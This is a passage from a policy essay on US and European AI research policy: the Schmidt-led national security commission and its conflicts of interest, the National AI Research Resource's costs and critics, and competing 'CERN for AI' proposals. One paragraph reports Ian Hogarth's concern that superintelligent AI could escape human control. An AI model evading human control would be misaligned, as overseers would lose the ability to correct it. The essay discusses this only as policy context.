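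Their argument has three parts. The first is military. Rivals will use AI in cyberattacks, disinformation and drone swarms that move too fast for human operators, so the United States needs AI to defend itself. The second concerns supply. A single plant, separated from China by 110 miles of water, made most of the most advanced chips. The third concerns values, with Chinese surveillance as the example of how an authoritarian state uses AI.

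Li had offered the Apollo programme as his model in 2015. The commissioners rejected that comparison in NSCAI's *Final Report*, because AI is not a single breakthrough and the contest has no finishing line like the moon. They asked for a reorganised government and a great deal of money:

- Non-defence AI research funding should double every year until it reached $32 billion a year in 2026, with a new National Technology Foundation to spend part of it.
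- The Pentagon's yearly budget for AI research should rise to $8 billion by 2025, when the armed forces were to be "AI-ready".
- About $35 billion should go into chip manufacturing, to keep the country at least two generations ahead of China.
- The vice president should lead a Technology Competitiveness Council in the White House.
- A new Digital Service Academy and a civilian reserve corps should supply the government with technical staff.

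They also wanted tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment, easier immigration for skilled workers and a shared national infrastructure for AI research. Schmidt and Work called $40 billion for AI research a "modest down payment" and expected hundreds of billions in federal spending over the coming years. They compared this spending to the interstate highway system, which cost $10 billion in 1956, or $96 billion in 2021 money.

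Defense One's *A Solid Plan to Compete with China in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) welcomed the report as the concrete and comprehensive plan the country needed. Critics worried that it would feed an arms race. The threat from China and the interests of the commissioners' companies both favored the report's advice, so it is difficult to tell which drove it. Schmidt and Work, however, worried that only a few big companies and powerful states would be able to make the largest breakthroughs, and they wanted to spread access to computing and data. Wider access was not an obvious goal for Amazon or Google to support, though the remedy included cloud computing, which both companies sell.

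### Testing, reliability and autonomous weapons

The safety content is more specific than in most strategies. In NSCAI's *Chapter 7*, the commissioners wrote that current AI systems are often brittle at the edge of their competence, open to attack and prone to bias, and that the traditional ways of testing military systems can't give enough assurance about them. They wanted:

- more federal research on the security and robustness of AI, and on making its workings interpretable
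- continuous testing at the Pentagon, with new tools and test ranges
- standards and performance measures from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards agency
- a full-time senior official for responsible AI in every department critical to national security and every branch of the armed forces
- audits, review of the riskiest systems, and a way for people to appeal against harm from a government AI system

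These proposals all concern AI that government agencies buy and use. The commissioners proposed no testing or reporting duty for companies that develop AI for everyone else, partly because Congress had asked about national security and defence. But they read that mandate broadly on economic questions, covering school education, patents and regional business clusters.

EPIC objected that the report proposed no limits on the use of AI for Congress to enact. Winters went further and accused the commission of paying "lip service" to privacy and accountability without making specific recommendations. This is an overstatement, since EPIC's own account of the case lists several specific proposals, including mandatory risk assessments, an independent auditor for AI systems and a task force to recommend legal restrictions. A fairer complaint is that the commission left the question of what to forbid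 to another body.

NSCAI's *Chapter 4* concludes that properly designed and tested autonomous weapons can comply with the laws of war if a human commander or operator authorises their use, and that existing Pentagon procedures were good enough to ensure this. The commissioners opposed a global ban, arguing that a treaty would take useful weapons from the United States and its allies, while promises from Russia or China "likely would be empty ones", a passage quoted in the Arms Control Association's *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers*.

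The commission was less sceptical of promises about nuclear weapons. It wanted the United States to declare that only humans may authorise a nuclear launch, and to seek the same commitment from Russia and China. It conceded that nobody could verify such a pledge but thought it might still calm a crisis. The two positions are consistent only because human control of nuclear launches was already US policy, so the pledge, unlike a ban on autonomous weapons, did not require the United States to give anything up. The commission also proposed talks with China on AI and crisis stability, and research into ways of verifying future arms control agreements.

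### Schmidt's investments

Schmidt filed a 38-page ethics disclosure when he joined the commission, far longer than those of his fellow members. EPIC's suit revealed that the form existed, but the government withheld its entire contents. In April 2022, six months after the commission closed, Winters used other sources to list some of Schmidt's interests. He was an early and substantial investor in Rebellion Defense, which sells AI to the military and had won several government contracts. He also held 20% of the hedge fund D. E. Shaw and had invested in the AI company Abacus.AI. The list mostly doesn't give investment dates, so it can't show exactly what he held while he was chairman.

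According to *Eric Schmidt Cozies Up to China's AI Industry*, a 2024 report by the watchdog group Tech Transparency Project, a nonprofit that Schmidt and his wife control put nearly $17 million into a fund in 2019. That fund feeds into Hillhouse Capital, a Chinese private equity firm with many AI holdings, including Baidu. In 2021, the commission's final report described Hillhouse as a "$60 billion behemoth" and an example of what the West was up against.

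The same investigation found emails from September 2019 in which an employee of Schmidt Futures, his private venture, asked commission staff to suggest people Schmidt could meet "in a personal capacity" on a trip to China. A research director at the commission replied that they would be happy to help. In China, Schmidt told a former deputy foreign minister that the United States should treat China as a competitor, not an enemy, according to a summary by Tsinghua University. He may well have been sincere both in that remark and in his public warnings.

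The commission's advice matched Schmidt's financial interests most closely on chips. The Schmidt Family Foundation held shares in Nvidia, Micron, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC and other chip firms, according to the Tech Transparency Project's *Eric Schmidt's Influence Machine Scored with the CHIPS Act*. A Schmidt investment firm also held nearly a million shares in the chipmaker Navitas. In a July 2022 letter to the Wall Street Journal, he called federal support for the industry "vital" without mentioning these holdings. A spokesperson replied that Schmidt had volunteered his time under administrations of both parties and had "fully complied with all necessary disclosure requirements".

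Even if that reply is true, it doesn't settle much, because the rules require little. Commissioners were federal employees, and Schmidt was a special government employee. Most people in that category at the Pentagon disclose their finances confidentially, according to the Department of Defense's *Ethics Guide for SGEs* (2024). The criminal conflict-of-interest statute covers particular matters, which probably excludes advice to raise spending across a whole sector. The rules do bar such employees from using a subordinate's official time for private purposes. The watchdog thinks the China emails may have breached this rule, but no court or ethics office has found that they did. Schmidt did have a conflict of interest, though there is no evidence that it changed a recommendation. The public learned how long his disclosure was but could not compare his stakes with the commission's advice.

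### What Congress adopted

The commissioners acted as drafters as well as advisers. NSCAI's *First Quarter Recommendations* (2020) explained that they would publish advice every quarter, before their final report, because Congress was writing its authorisation and budget bills that year. They attached funding figures and ready-made legal text to this advice. The final report also included draft laws and draft executive orders.

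The commission succeeded in getting small measures into law. Its former spokesperson told the AI newsletter The Batch (*U.S. AI Strategy In Gear*, 2021) that lawmakers put 19 of the commission's recommendations into the defence act for fiscal year 2021. These ranged from testing recruits' computational thinking to funding civilian AI research. The same article credits the commission with shaping over 190 laws in 2021, but that figure is almost certainly a count of bills, not only laws. The commission said that September that it had inspired hundreds of bills, some of which had become law.

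Representatives Jim Langevin, a Democrat, and Elise Stefanik, a Republican, offered 11 amendments to the next year's defence act based on the commission's work. Langevin announced that they passed in committee by voice vote, according to Vote Smart, a collection of politicians' statements. Congress also required the Pentagon to report what it had done about the commission's recommendations and how much it had spent, according to *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2022, Section 247*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws.

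The government exceeded one of the commission's two largest funding requests and fell far short of the other. Congress passed the CHIPS and Science Act in July 2022 with $52 billion for the chip industry and a 25% tax credit for its investments, well above the $35 billion the commission had suggested. Research funding changed little by comparison. According to *Innovation Lightbulb*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, the federal government spent about $3.3 billion on non-defence AI research in fiscal year 2025, while the commission's schedule called for $16 billion.

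Schmidt's share of the credit for the chip money is disputed. The Tech Transparency Project traces the act's research provisions to a $100 billion proposal from 2019, on which the Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer said he had "received input" from Schmidt. Senator Michael Bennet said that his amendments to a later version drew on the commission's recommendations, and Schmidt told Nikkei Asia that the commission had "played a big role" in getting it through the Senate. Schmidt and his wife had given Schumer the legal maximum in three of four election cycles, and Schmidt had given more than $3 million to a political committee linked to Schumer. But Congress had strong reasons of its own to act, because carmakers were short of chips and the United States depended on Taiwan for them. Schmidt also had an incentive to claim credit.

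The commission's defenders can say that it gave expert advice, which elected lawmakers adopted. Congress asked for the advice, chose most of the advisers and knew who employed them. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported that Langevin and Stefanik were proud of having helped create the commission. Lawmakers then adopted the recommendations they liked and left out most of the research money, which is evidence against the idea that the companies were in control.

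The defence is strongest on the research budget, where Congress made its own decision, and weaker on the small provisions. Members of Congress had created the commission because they needed expertise, so few of them could check its draft text independently. A voice vote also leaves no record of who supported what. Lawmakers could not weigh Schmidt's financial interests in any detail if his disclosure was confidential. Wei and colleagues' test for capture has two parts, industry influence and harm to the public. The influence is well documented here, but the harm is much less clear, because there is a good case that better testing of military AI and more chip factories outside Taiwan serve the public.

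### The Special Competitive Studies Project

When the commission closed, Schmidt, Work and the commission's executive director, Ylli Bajraktari, continued it privately as the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP). Schmidt's nonprofit funds SCSP, which hired at least a dozen of the commission's staff. They modelled it on a Cold War study project of the Rockefeller family. Bajraktari said that Schmidt and the former secretary of state Henry Kissinger liked the model for its "focus on a competitor".

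The records and open-meetings laws don't apply to private organisations, so the staff who had worked under McFadden's order could now do similar work without being bound by it. SCSP has also been blunter about regulation than the commission was. Winters cites an SCSP blog post that attributed protective AI rules to "FOMO" (fear of missing out) and "virtue signaling". Schmidt said in December 2021 that the country should "wait until something bad happens" before working out how to regulate AI.

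Other people from the commission moved into investment. An employee of Schmidt Futures incorporated America's Frontier Fund in September 2021, a month before the commission closed, and Louie became its president. White House records indicate that in August, while he was still a commissioner, Louie had met a White House official who had previously worked for the commission to discuss the fund. In its registration documents, the fund projected $100 million in government contracts by the end of 2023. Its spokesperson said in 2023 that it had neither applied for nor received money under the CHIPS Act.

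SCSP has kept pressing for the money that Congress didn't provide. In a September 2024 white paper, SCSP (2024) complained that federal spending on AI research was far short of the commission's $32 billion target and that the CHIPS and Science Act was still underfunded. It called for more non-defence research money and for "moonshot" goals. Schmidt still chaired SCSP in June 2025, when it held its AI+ Expo in Washington, which Goldman (2025) featured in *Big AI isn’t just lobbying Washington—it’s joining it*. Although he had urged the government since 2019 to race China on AI, that year he also argued against a US Manhattan Project for superintelligent AI.

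## The US National AI Research Resource

The Schmidt commission's final report included a shared national infrastructure for AI research, an idea that had started as a university campaign. It became the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which gives American researchers and students access to compute, data and AI models they could not otherwise afford. The National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency that funds academic science, launched it as a pilot in January 2024 and began turning it into a permanent programme in September 2026. Although the idea was not theirs, company leaders backed it in Congress, two of them sat on the task force that planned it, and technology companies now supply part of what it offers.

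### What universities lack

Companies produced more than 90% of the notable AI models that Stanford's AI Index tracked for 2025 (Klosowski, *US should help hospitals and universities build AI*, 2026). The shift toward companies began years earlier. *Building a National AI Research Resource* (Ho, King and colleagues, 2021) examined 15 well-known AI breakthroughs from 2012 to 2018 that OpenAI had listed. Eleven came from companies, including all eight from 2015 onwards.

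Cost is a large part of the explanation. Ho and colleagues cite an estimate of more than $25 million for training AlphaGo Zero, a later version of AlphaGo. The Robotics Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, a leading academic centre, had a total budget of $90 million in 2019. Researchers moved to industry because it had more money. In 2011 new AI PhDs were about equally likely to go into industry and academia, but ten years later two-thirds went into industry and less than a quarter into academia.

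Companies also have their customers' data. Governments hold large datasets too, but academics often have to negotiate with each agency separately to use them. Ho and colleagues therefore wanted to put public data and computing in the same place.

Ho and colleagues acknowledge that not all academic AI research needs this much compute. The case for public money is that it would support work companies have little reason to do, such as basic research with no foreseeable product and independent audits of the companies' own models.

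### From an open letter to a task force

Fei-Fei Li and John Etchemendy, co-directors of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), first proposed a "National Research Cloud" in 2019, according to VentureBeat's *AWS, Google, and Mozilla back national AI research cloud bill in Congress* (2020). In March 2020 HAI published a letter to the president and Congress supporting the idea, signed by the leaders of 22 universities. Axios' *Stanford experts call for national resource for AI research* (2020) illustrated the cost of AI research with Google's chatbot Meena, which needed nearly $1.5 million of computing to train.

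In June 2020 members of both parties introduced a bill to set up a task force that would plan the resource. DatacenterDynamics' *Big tech and major research institutes back US national AI cloud initiative* lists Amazon Web Services, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mozilla and Nvidia among the bill's supporters. Schmidt and Work endorsed it on behalf of their commission. Jeff Dean, who led Google's research division, said in a statement quoted by The Washington Times (2020) that the resource would speed up American progress in AI. Congress passed the bill as part of the defence act for fiscal year 2021.

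Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft could have gained a new public customer from a "research cloud", and they had ties to HAI, the institute that proposed it. Ho and colleagues disclose that all four companies, as well as OpenAI, gave HAI money and cloud computing, and that one of the paper's authors had lobbied Congress for the bill. They state that no donor was involved in researching or producing the paper, but their list of guest lecturers and interviewees includes Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, who sat on Schmidt's commission. These ties look like the academic capture that Wei's interviewees described. However, the disclosures are unusually full, and the paper recommended a trial of publicly owned machines, which a cloud company is unlikely to have asked for.

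The task force started work in June 2021 with 12 members, split equally between government, academia and private organisations. The private members were:

- Andrew Moore, a vice president of Google Cloud, who had also served on Schmidt's commission
- Daniela Braga, founder and chief executive of Defined.ai, which sells AI training data
- Oren Etzioni, chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit laboratory
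- Mark Dean, whom the task force listed without an employer and who presumably held the fourth private seat

Only Moore and Braga were listed as company leaders. Academics on the task force had interests too. Li had proposed the resource, and Dan Stanzione ran the Texas Advanced Computing Center, a university supercomputing centre that could expect to host part of it. The task force worked more openly than Schmidt's commission had at first, with 11 public meetings and two rounds of public comment.

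In *Recommendations on Implementing Initial Findings and Recommendations* (2022), Stanford HAI welcomed the task force's interim report and wrote that most of its recommendations "aligned very closely" with the institute's own paper. Li sat on the task force, so the match probably reflects Stanford's influence.

### The 2023 plan

The NAIRR Task Force published its plan, *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem*, in January 2023 and asked for $2.6 billion over six years. Of this, $2.25 billion would pay for computing, data, software and training, at $375 million a year. Another $370 million would pay for an organisation to run the resource, and $30 million for outside evaluation. To estimate the budget, the task force started from one agency's past spending on advanced computing, about $53 million per 1,000 users, and allowed for growth in the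 number of AI researchers.

Under the plan, NSF would be the resource's administrative home, and a steering committee of senior officials from several agencies would set its strategy. An independent operator outside government would run the resource day to day, while universities, national laboratories and companies would compete to provide most of the machines. Four boards would advise the operator on science, technology, ethics and users' needs. The task force wanted the technology board to represent mainly industry and government, which would have let companies regularly advise on what the resource bought.

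The main users would be researchers and students at American universities, nonprofits and federal agencies, along with small businesses that held certain federal research grants. Anyone eligible could get about $1,000 worth of computing within two weeks by filling in a simple form. Expert reviewers would consider larger requests four times a year. All users would take annual training on privacy and civil rights, and a public project registry would show who was doing what.

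The task force made trustworthy AI one of its four goals and listed AI safety among the fields that would benefit. But none of the three budget lines reserved money for safety research.

Even with full funding, the resource would not have closed the gap. The task force estimated that the initial capacity could let up to 40 teams a year work at the scale of GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020. The proposed $375 million a year is about a thousandth of private investment in US AI in 2025.

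### Owned machines, rented cloud or donated credits

The government can obtain compute for researchers in three ways, and different organisations gain from each.

1. It can pay for a publicly owned machine. Chipmakers and contractors then sell the hardware once, and the university or national laboratory that houses it receives money to run it. Baidu's Robin Li had asked the Chinese state for something similar in 2015.
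2. It can rent time from commercial cloud companies, which earn money on every hour that researchers use.
3. It can accept donated credits and access to models. This costs the taxpayer very little, but the donor decides how much to give and for how long, and students learn to work with the donor's tools.

How much more renting costs than owning depends on the assumptions. Suppose, for example, that the government has $100 million to spend on computing time. The task force expected its $375 million a year to support 140 to 180 million hours of use on computers with four AI chips each. At the midpoint of 160 million hours, an hour costs about $2.34, which can serve as an estimate of the hourly cost of an owned machine.

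For the cloud price, Ho and colleagues cite a study of Purdue University's computing cluster. Over five years, Amazon's cloud cost 2.73 times as much as the cluster, Microsoft's 3.24 times as much and Google's 5.54 times as much. Applying these ratios to the public machine assumes that they hold for AI chips, that researchers keep the machine as busy as Purdue's, and that the cloud companies offer no further discount.

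| How the $100 million is spent | Cost per hour | Hours bought | Researchers served, at 1,000 hours each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Owned machine | $2.34 | 42.7 million | 42,700 |
| Amazon cloud | $6.40 | 15.6 million | 15,600 |
| Microsoft cloud | $7.59 | 13.2 million | 13,200 |
| Google cloud | $12.98 | 7.7 million | 7,700 |

The result depends most on how heavily the machine is used, because an owned machine costs nearly the same when idle, while a cloud customer can stop paying. Owning would remain cheaper than renting from Amazon until use fell to about 37% of the assumed level. Amazon could also match the cost of owning with a discount of about 63%.

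The hourly cost is a rough estimate, because the $375 million also covers data and training, and some of the computing would itself have been rented. The Purdue ratios are several years old, and cloud prices change quickly. But the cloud was also more expensive in other comparisons in the Stanford paper. Indiana University put the cost of one of its supercomputers at $10.1 million, against $24.9 million for three years of reserved time on Amazon. Compute Canada, which provides computing to Canadian academics, found in 2016 that the cloud would cost it 4 to 10 times as much as its own clusters.

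The main arguments for the cloud are speed and convenience. Commercial capacity already exists, many researchers know the software, and the provider pays to replace old chips. Etchemendy told *Science* that building a supercomputer centre would be a "huge mistake" because it would be obsolete within a few years. To address this, the task force planned to replace about a third of the resources every two years. That approach also has costs, since operations account for about 55% of a typical six-year award and buying the machine for 45%.

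The cloud has also become less convenient for small research groups. *Possible Futures for Cloud Cost Models* (2025) argues that on-demand pricing no longer works well when many customers compete for the same machines, and that reserving capacity costs more than a small group can afford.

Ho and colleagues recommended starting with cloud computing, because it was quick, and testing a publicly owned system for the long run. The task force also chose a mix, including at least one machine able to train a model with a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training).

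### The pilot and its standing in 2026

NSF launched a pilot in 2024 without waiting for the $2.6 billion. The pilot combines public supercomputers with contributions from companies, and its partners include Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft (Government Executive, 2026). By September 2025 it had connected more than 400 research teams with resources from 14 federal agencies and 28 private partners, according to CPS-VO's *NSF Announces Funding to Establish the National AI Research Resource Operations Center*. A year later it had connected about 900 teams and educators across all 50 states, as Bruch reports in *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (2026).

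That is fast growth, but the task force had wanted enough capacity at launch for 50,000 researchers. When it wrote its plan, existing federal computing was already oversubscribed by about 125%. The pilot's small size therefore probably reflects limited compute more than limited demand from researchers.

It is harder to tell how much of the pilot goes to safety. The programme's stated aims include interpretability, security and trust, but when NSF and the San Diego Supercomputer Center announced the next stage, they gave only overall totals and no count of safety projects. One of the center's deputy directors said the work aligns with the White House's Genesis Mission, which uses AI to speed up scientific discovery.

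The next stage is an operations centre, which NSF announced in September 2026. The San Diego center will run it with Stanzione's Texas center for $35 million over five years, or $7 million a year. The task force wanted $60 million a year for the same job. According to GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*, the award excludes research and infrastructure purchases, so the money can't buy machines. NSF has a separate $100 million programme for state and regional computing hubs.

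A member of the task force therefore leads one of the two institutions that won the contract, and another member, Michael Norman, was a professor at the university that houses the other. NSF awarded the money through an open call more than two years after the plan came out, and both centres have decades of relevant experience. Still, universities are the clearest institutional beneficiaries so far.

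The resource also has no statute behind it. It depends on NSF's own budget, which makes it easier to shrink or end than a programme established by Congress. Industry groups have pressed for legislation, beginning with the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Coalition Letter for NAIRR Authorization* (2023). In September 2024 the software trade association SIIA (2024) and other groups, including the Federation of American Scientists, urged the House to pass the CREATE AI Act, which would write the resource into law. NSF issued its call for an operations centre a year later, before the bill had passed.

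### The charge that it feeds the cloud companies

The strongest criticism came in October 2021, before the task force had written anything, when the AI Now Institute and the research group Data & Society (2021) asked it to recommend against shared research infrastructure. They argued that only the large technology companies could provide enough compute in the short or medium term, so the government would have to license it from the firms whose dominance it wanted to offset by "democratising" AI research.

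The two groups also warned that cloud companies would be harder to regulate once universities relied on them. These companies supply the software and working environment as well as the raw computing, and so shape how researchers do AI research. In FedScoop's *Researchers argue National AI Research Resource will entrench Big Tech*, AI Now co-founder Meredith Whittaker called the plan a "large subsidy going directly to Big Tech". The groups wanted the money to go to scholarships, neglected fields such as the social study of AI, and ways for communities to influence how AI is used on them. They also wanted the task force to pause until it had solved the privacy problems of sharing government data.

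Ho and colleagues, whose paper came out the same month, conceded part of this, writing that the resource would not prevent power from concentrating in the technology industry and was "neither a tool of antitrust" nor a way of certifying ethical AI. But they argued that it would let more people examine AI, including academics who wanted to audit the companies' models. They also pointed to the trial of public machines as a way to avoid permanent reliance on the cloud. They wanted to bar anyone with a conflict of interest involving a supplier from reviewing proposals for computing time.

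The subsidy Whittaker predicted has been far smaller than she feared, largely because the $2.6 billion has not arrived. The two groups were also too pessimistic about public alternatives. According to Salmon's *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (2026), Britain has put £250 million into a research resource that began with supercomputers at two universities, and has promised to make it twenty times larger by 2030.

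Their warning about dependence has held up better. Sarah Myers West of AI Now repeated the institute's doubts about the programme after the pilot began, in Marketplace's *Who benefits from a national AI program?* (2024). The companies now donate to the programme, which saves public money but leaves researchers relying on their goodwill. If Nvidia or Microsoft stopped contributing, the operations centre could not use its $35 million to buy replacement machines.

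## Proposals for a CERN for AI

People who call for a "CERN for AI" want several countries to pay for AI research together, as European states have done for particle physics since 1954. Academics, investors and the head of a leading AI laboratory have all used the phrase, but for very different institutions. The European Union has applied it to its largest AI investment programme, in which private partners are to supply most of the money.

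### What CERN is

CERN, the European Organization for Nuclear Research, runs a particle physics laboratory in Geneva. More than 20 governments belong to it, and no company owns a share. The founding states set the rules in CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), and five of them bear on AI:

- Each member state pays according to its national income, averaged over three years.
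- Each has one vote in the governing council, however much it pays. Most decisions need a simple majority, and budgets need two-thirds.
- The director-general and staff may not take instructions from any government.
- CERN must publish its results or make them generally available in some other way.
- CERN "shall have no concern with work for military requirements".

The states also confined CERN to research "of a pure scientific and fundamental character", and let each member withhold any information whose release it thinks would harm its security. CERN has no authority over physics elsewhere, so other laboratories can build accelerators without its permission.

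### Five proposals under one name

Miles Brundage, who formerly led policy research at OpenAI, slightly prefers "CERN for AI" to "Manhattan Project for AI" in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, but notes that either can refer to various things. His own version of a CERN for AI is one of many.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made an early case for a CERN for AI in a 2017 New York Times essay. He had worked in universities and founded a start-up, Geometric Intelligence, that Uber had just bought. He thought that university laboratories were too small to teach machines to read, because the task needs simultaneous advances in grammar, knowledge and inference. In his view, corporate laboratories had the resources but concentrated on narrow problems such as placing advertisements. He proposed an international mission to teach machines to read, with AI as a public good "rather than the property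 of a privileged few", but didn't discuss safety.

Marcus was wrong about the companies. Within a few years corporate laboratories had built models that read fluently using deep learning, which he thought insufficient. His worry about ownership has held up better, since the companies own the best of those models.

European academics wanted something closer to the original CERN. Holger Hoos, a computer scientist who co-founded the CLAIRE network of European AI laboratories in 2018, has called a CERN for AI a "beacon" that would "attract talent from all over the world", according to an essay from the London think tank Chatham House. It would be a large public research centre that gives scientists an alternative to American companies. CERN's founders similarly hoped to stop a post-war brain drain to the United States. Academics would benefit most from the centre, as universities did from the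 American research resource. *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*, by Reddel and Pataki, criticised the earlier proposals for focusing too narrowly on the use of AI in science and academia.

The investor Ian Hogarth argued for containing dangerous AI research in *We must slow down the race to God-like AI*, published in the Financial Times in April 2023. By "God-like AI" he meant a superintelligent system that learns and develops on its own and could escape human control. In a thought experiment he called "The Island", experts would build such systems only inside a highly secure facility with no connection to outside networks. All other attempts would be illegal, and nobody could sell the results until the experts had proved them safe. Hogarth cited CERN as a precedent for having an intergovernmental body do potentially dangerous research without a profit motive.

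Hogarth's proposal keeps CERN's public ownership but not its openness, and it adds a legal monopoly, which CERN has never had.

Hogarth disclosed his interests in the essay. He had backed more than 50 AI start-ups since 2014 and held shares in Anthropic and in Helsing, a European defence company. He nevertheless supported "a practical plan to transform these companies into a Cern-like organisation", which might have cost him much of the value of his Anthropic stake. However, the plan would have left narrower AI systems in private hands under rules like those for new drugs, and he intended to keep investing in them. Two months later the British government put him in charge of its new AI taskforce, which became the AI Safety Institute. The institute tests companies' models, but Britain did not adopt the island or the ban.

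Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, wanted a CERN for AI safety as one of three bodies. He told the Guardian in October 2023 that governments should start with something like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses research for them, as reported in OODA Loop's *AI risk must be treated as seriously as climate crisis*. Next he wanted "an equivalent of a Cern for AI safety", and perhaps one day a counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. He cautioned that none of these analogies was "directly applicable" to AI, according to Slashdot's *AI Risk Must Be Treated As Seriously As Climate Crisis* (2023).

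Hassabis's proposal included inspectors to check what others were building, which a laboratory like CERN can't do. It also would have required much less of the companies than Hogarth's. Google DeepMind would have kept its models, and a public body would have paid for safety research that the company could use.

| Proposal | Purpose | Who runs it | Openness | Safety role |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
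| Marcus, 2017 | Teach machines to read | An international mission | Results for everyone | None stated |
| European academics, from 2018 | Keep talent and research in Europe | A public research centre | Open science | One field among several |
| Hogarth, 2023 | Contain the most dangerous work | An intergovernmental body that absorbs the companies | Closed until proved safe | The main purpose |
| Hassabis, 2023 | Study AI safety | An international body alongside the companies | Not specified | The main purpose, with separate inspectors |
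| Centre for Future Generations, 2025 | Build trustworthy AI and make Europe more competitive | Member states, with companies as advisers | Open by default, closed at high risk | At least a quarter of resources for foundational research |

### The Centre for Future Generations' institution

The most detailed design is in *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), from the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank. The paper acknowledges input from policy researchers from Google DeepMind and formerly of OpenAI, among others. This documents contact with the industry, but people from AI companies commonly comment on such drafts, and the proposed design gives companies no vote.

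The Centre for Future Generations proposed an institution to develop trustworthy general-purpose AI at a cost of €30–35 billion over its first three years. Governments, the EU and private partners would provide most of the money, and the rest would come from licences and renting out computers. At least 25% of computing and staff spending would go to foundational research, such as working out what happens inside a model or designing systems with mathematically guaranteed limits. The Centre expected that without a fixed share, spending would shift towards quick commercial results.

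For most research topics, programme directors like those at the US defence research agency DARPA would give grants to universities and companies across Europe. Each director would first have three months to refine a plan and defend it before the institution's leaders. For sensitive topics, such as AI that finds security flaws, the institution's own staff would do the research in a secure central facility.

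The release of models would also depend on risk:

1. The institution would publish its early models openly, so that small firms could build on them.
2. If a model could help someone make a cyberweapon or a pathogen, only approved firms would receive its weights (the numbers that a model learns in training).
3. If the danger were extreme, the institution would keep the weights and let customers use the model only through its own service.

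Politicians from the member countries would sit on the board and set strategy, but leave daily decisions to the staff. The Centre chose politicians over scientists because AI is already a political subject, and it feared that an apparently neutral board would invite "backdoor influence". The founding members would be the EU and European Economic Area countries, plus Britain, Switzerland and Canada. Less trusted countries could join at a lower level, without access to the most sensitive work.

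The Centre preferred a Joint Undertaking to a new treaty. This is a type of partnership that EU law already allows, and one already runs the EU's shared supercomputers. It would be much quicker to set up than a treaty, but it would put the EU at the centre of the institution, whereas CERN is independent of the EU.

### What the European Union adopted

Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, took up the idea in July 2024. She promised a European AI Research Council to "pool all of our resources, similar to the approach taken with CERN" (The Next Web, 2024). The plan had no budget and few details at that stage.

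European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen announced InvestAI, which aimed to mobilise €200 billion, at the Paris AI summit on 11 February 2025. Companies and investors had pledged €150 billion through the EU AI Champions Initiative, a coalition of more than 60 companies organised by the American venture capital firm General Catalyst. The Commission would add €50 billion. A €20 billion fund would help to build four AI gigafactories, data centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each. Von der Leyen described the partnership as "akin to a CERN for AI".

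The headline €150 billion is a voluntary commitment over several years, and the investors would presumably have spent some of it on European AI anyway. The Commission took its first contributions from existing EU programmes.

The gigafactories responded to a real shortage. The EU had already begun a network of smaller "AI factories", but it capped the computing investment in each at €400 million. The Centre estimates that this is enough to buy and connect about 5,000 top Nvidia chips, while OpenAI and other companies were building clusters of more than 100,000.

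Private partners get favourable terms. The EU's money in the fund is meant to absorb risk for the other investors. Under rules the Commission proposed in July 2025, the EU would pay up to 17% of the cost of a gigafactory's computing equipment, and the participating countries would have to contribute at least as much. If both paid 17%, private partners would supply the other 66%. By then the Commission had raised its target to as many as five sites and received 76 expressions of interest from 16 countries. EU governments approved the legal changes in January 2026, but the Commission had not yet chosen any sites.

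Von der Leyen made her promise seven months before the Champions Initiative appeared, so company leaders did not originate this plan, but their pledges account for three-quarters of the headline sum. In July 2025 the initiative also organised an open letter in which more than 40 executives asked the Commission to suspend parts of the AI Act, the EU's main AI law, for two years. That November the Commission proposed postponing some of those parts, though several governments had also pressed for a delay. The equipment money will go largely to Nvidia, which makes most of the chips such sites need.

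The research council survives in a much smaller form as the Resource for AI Science in Europe (RAISE), which the Commission launched as a pilot in November 2025 with about €107 million. RAISE is a virtual institute that coordinates computing, data, funding and researchers, and it has no laboratory of its own. In a submission to the Commission, the Centre for Future Generations had called it a promising start that could become the research hub of a CERN for AI "if designed properly". The Centre wanted about 300 times the pilot's budget for its own proposed institution. The quarter it reserved for foundational research would be worth at least €7.5 billion, or 70 times the pilot's budget.

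| CERN feature | Gigafactories | RAISE pilot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Treaty among states | No, a partnership under EU law | No, an EU programme |
| Shared public funding | In part, with private partners paying most | Yes, from the EU research budget |
| Published results | No general duty on commercial users | Yes, because EU research grants require open publication |
| No military work | No such ban in the announcement | Yes, because the research budget is for civilian work |
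| One shared laboratory | No, up to five sites | No, a network |

The programme with the least money therefore follows CERN's principles most closely. *The European Commission is playing with words*, an article in Science|Business, makes a similar complaint and argues for a single pan-European centre. The Commission could answer that Europe needs computing capacity more urgently than another research institute, and that private investors will not pay for a laboratory that has to give its results away.

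### How Hassabis's proposal changed

Hassabis supported the CERN idea for years. In *Demis Hassabis Google DeepMind the podcast*, a listener's notes on an interview, he still calls it the best path for the final few years before AGI. At Davos in January 2026, a Bloomberg journalist asked whether he would advocate a pause in building bigger models if every other company agreed. He replied "I think so" and said he had always dreamed of a scientific collaboration near the threshold of AGI, according to New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026).

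He had also grown doubtful that countries would cooperate. In February 2025 he told Axios (2025) that a race makes AI harder to keep safe, that rules work only if most nations accept them, and that this "seems to be very difficult for the world to do". That June he again called some form of international cooperation essential, in The Star's *Google Deepmind CEO says global AI cooperation 'difficult'* (2025).

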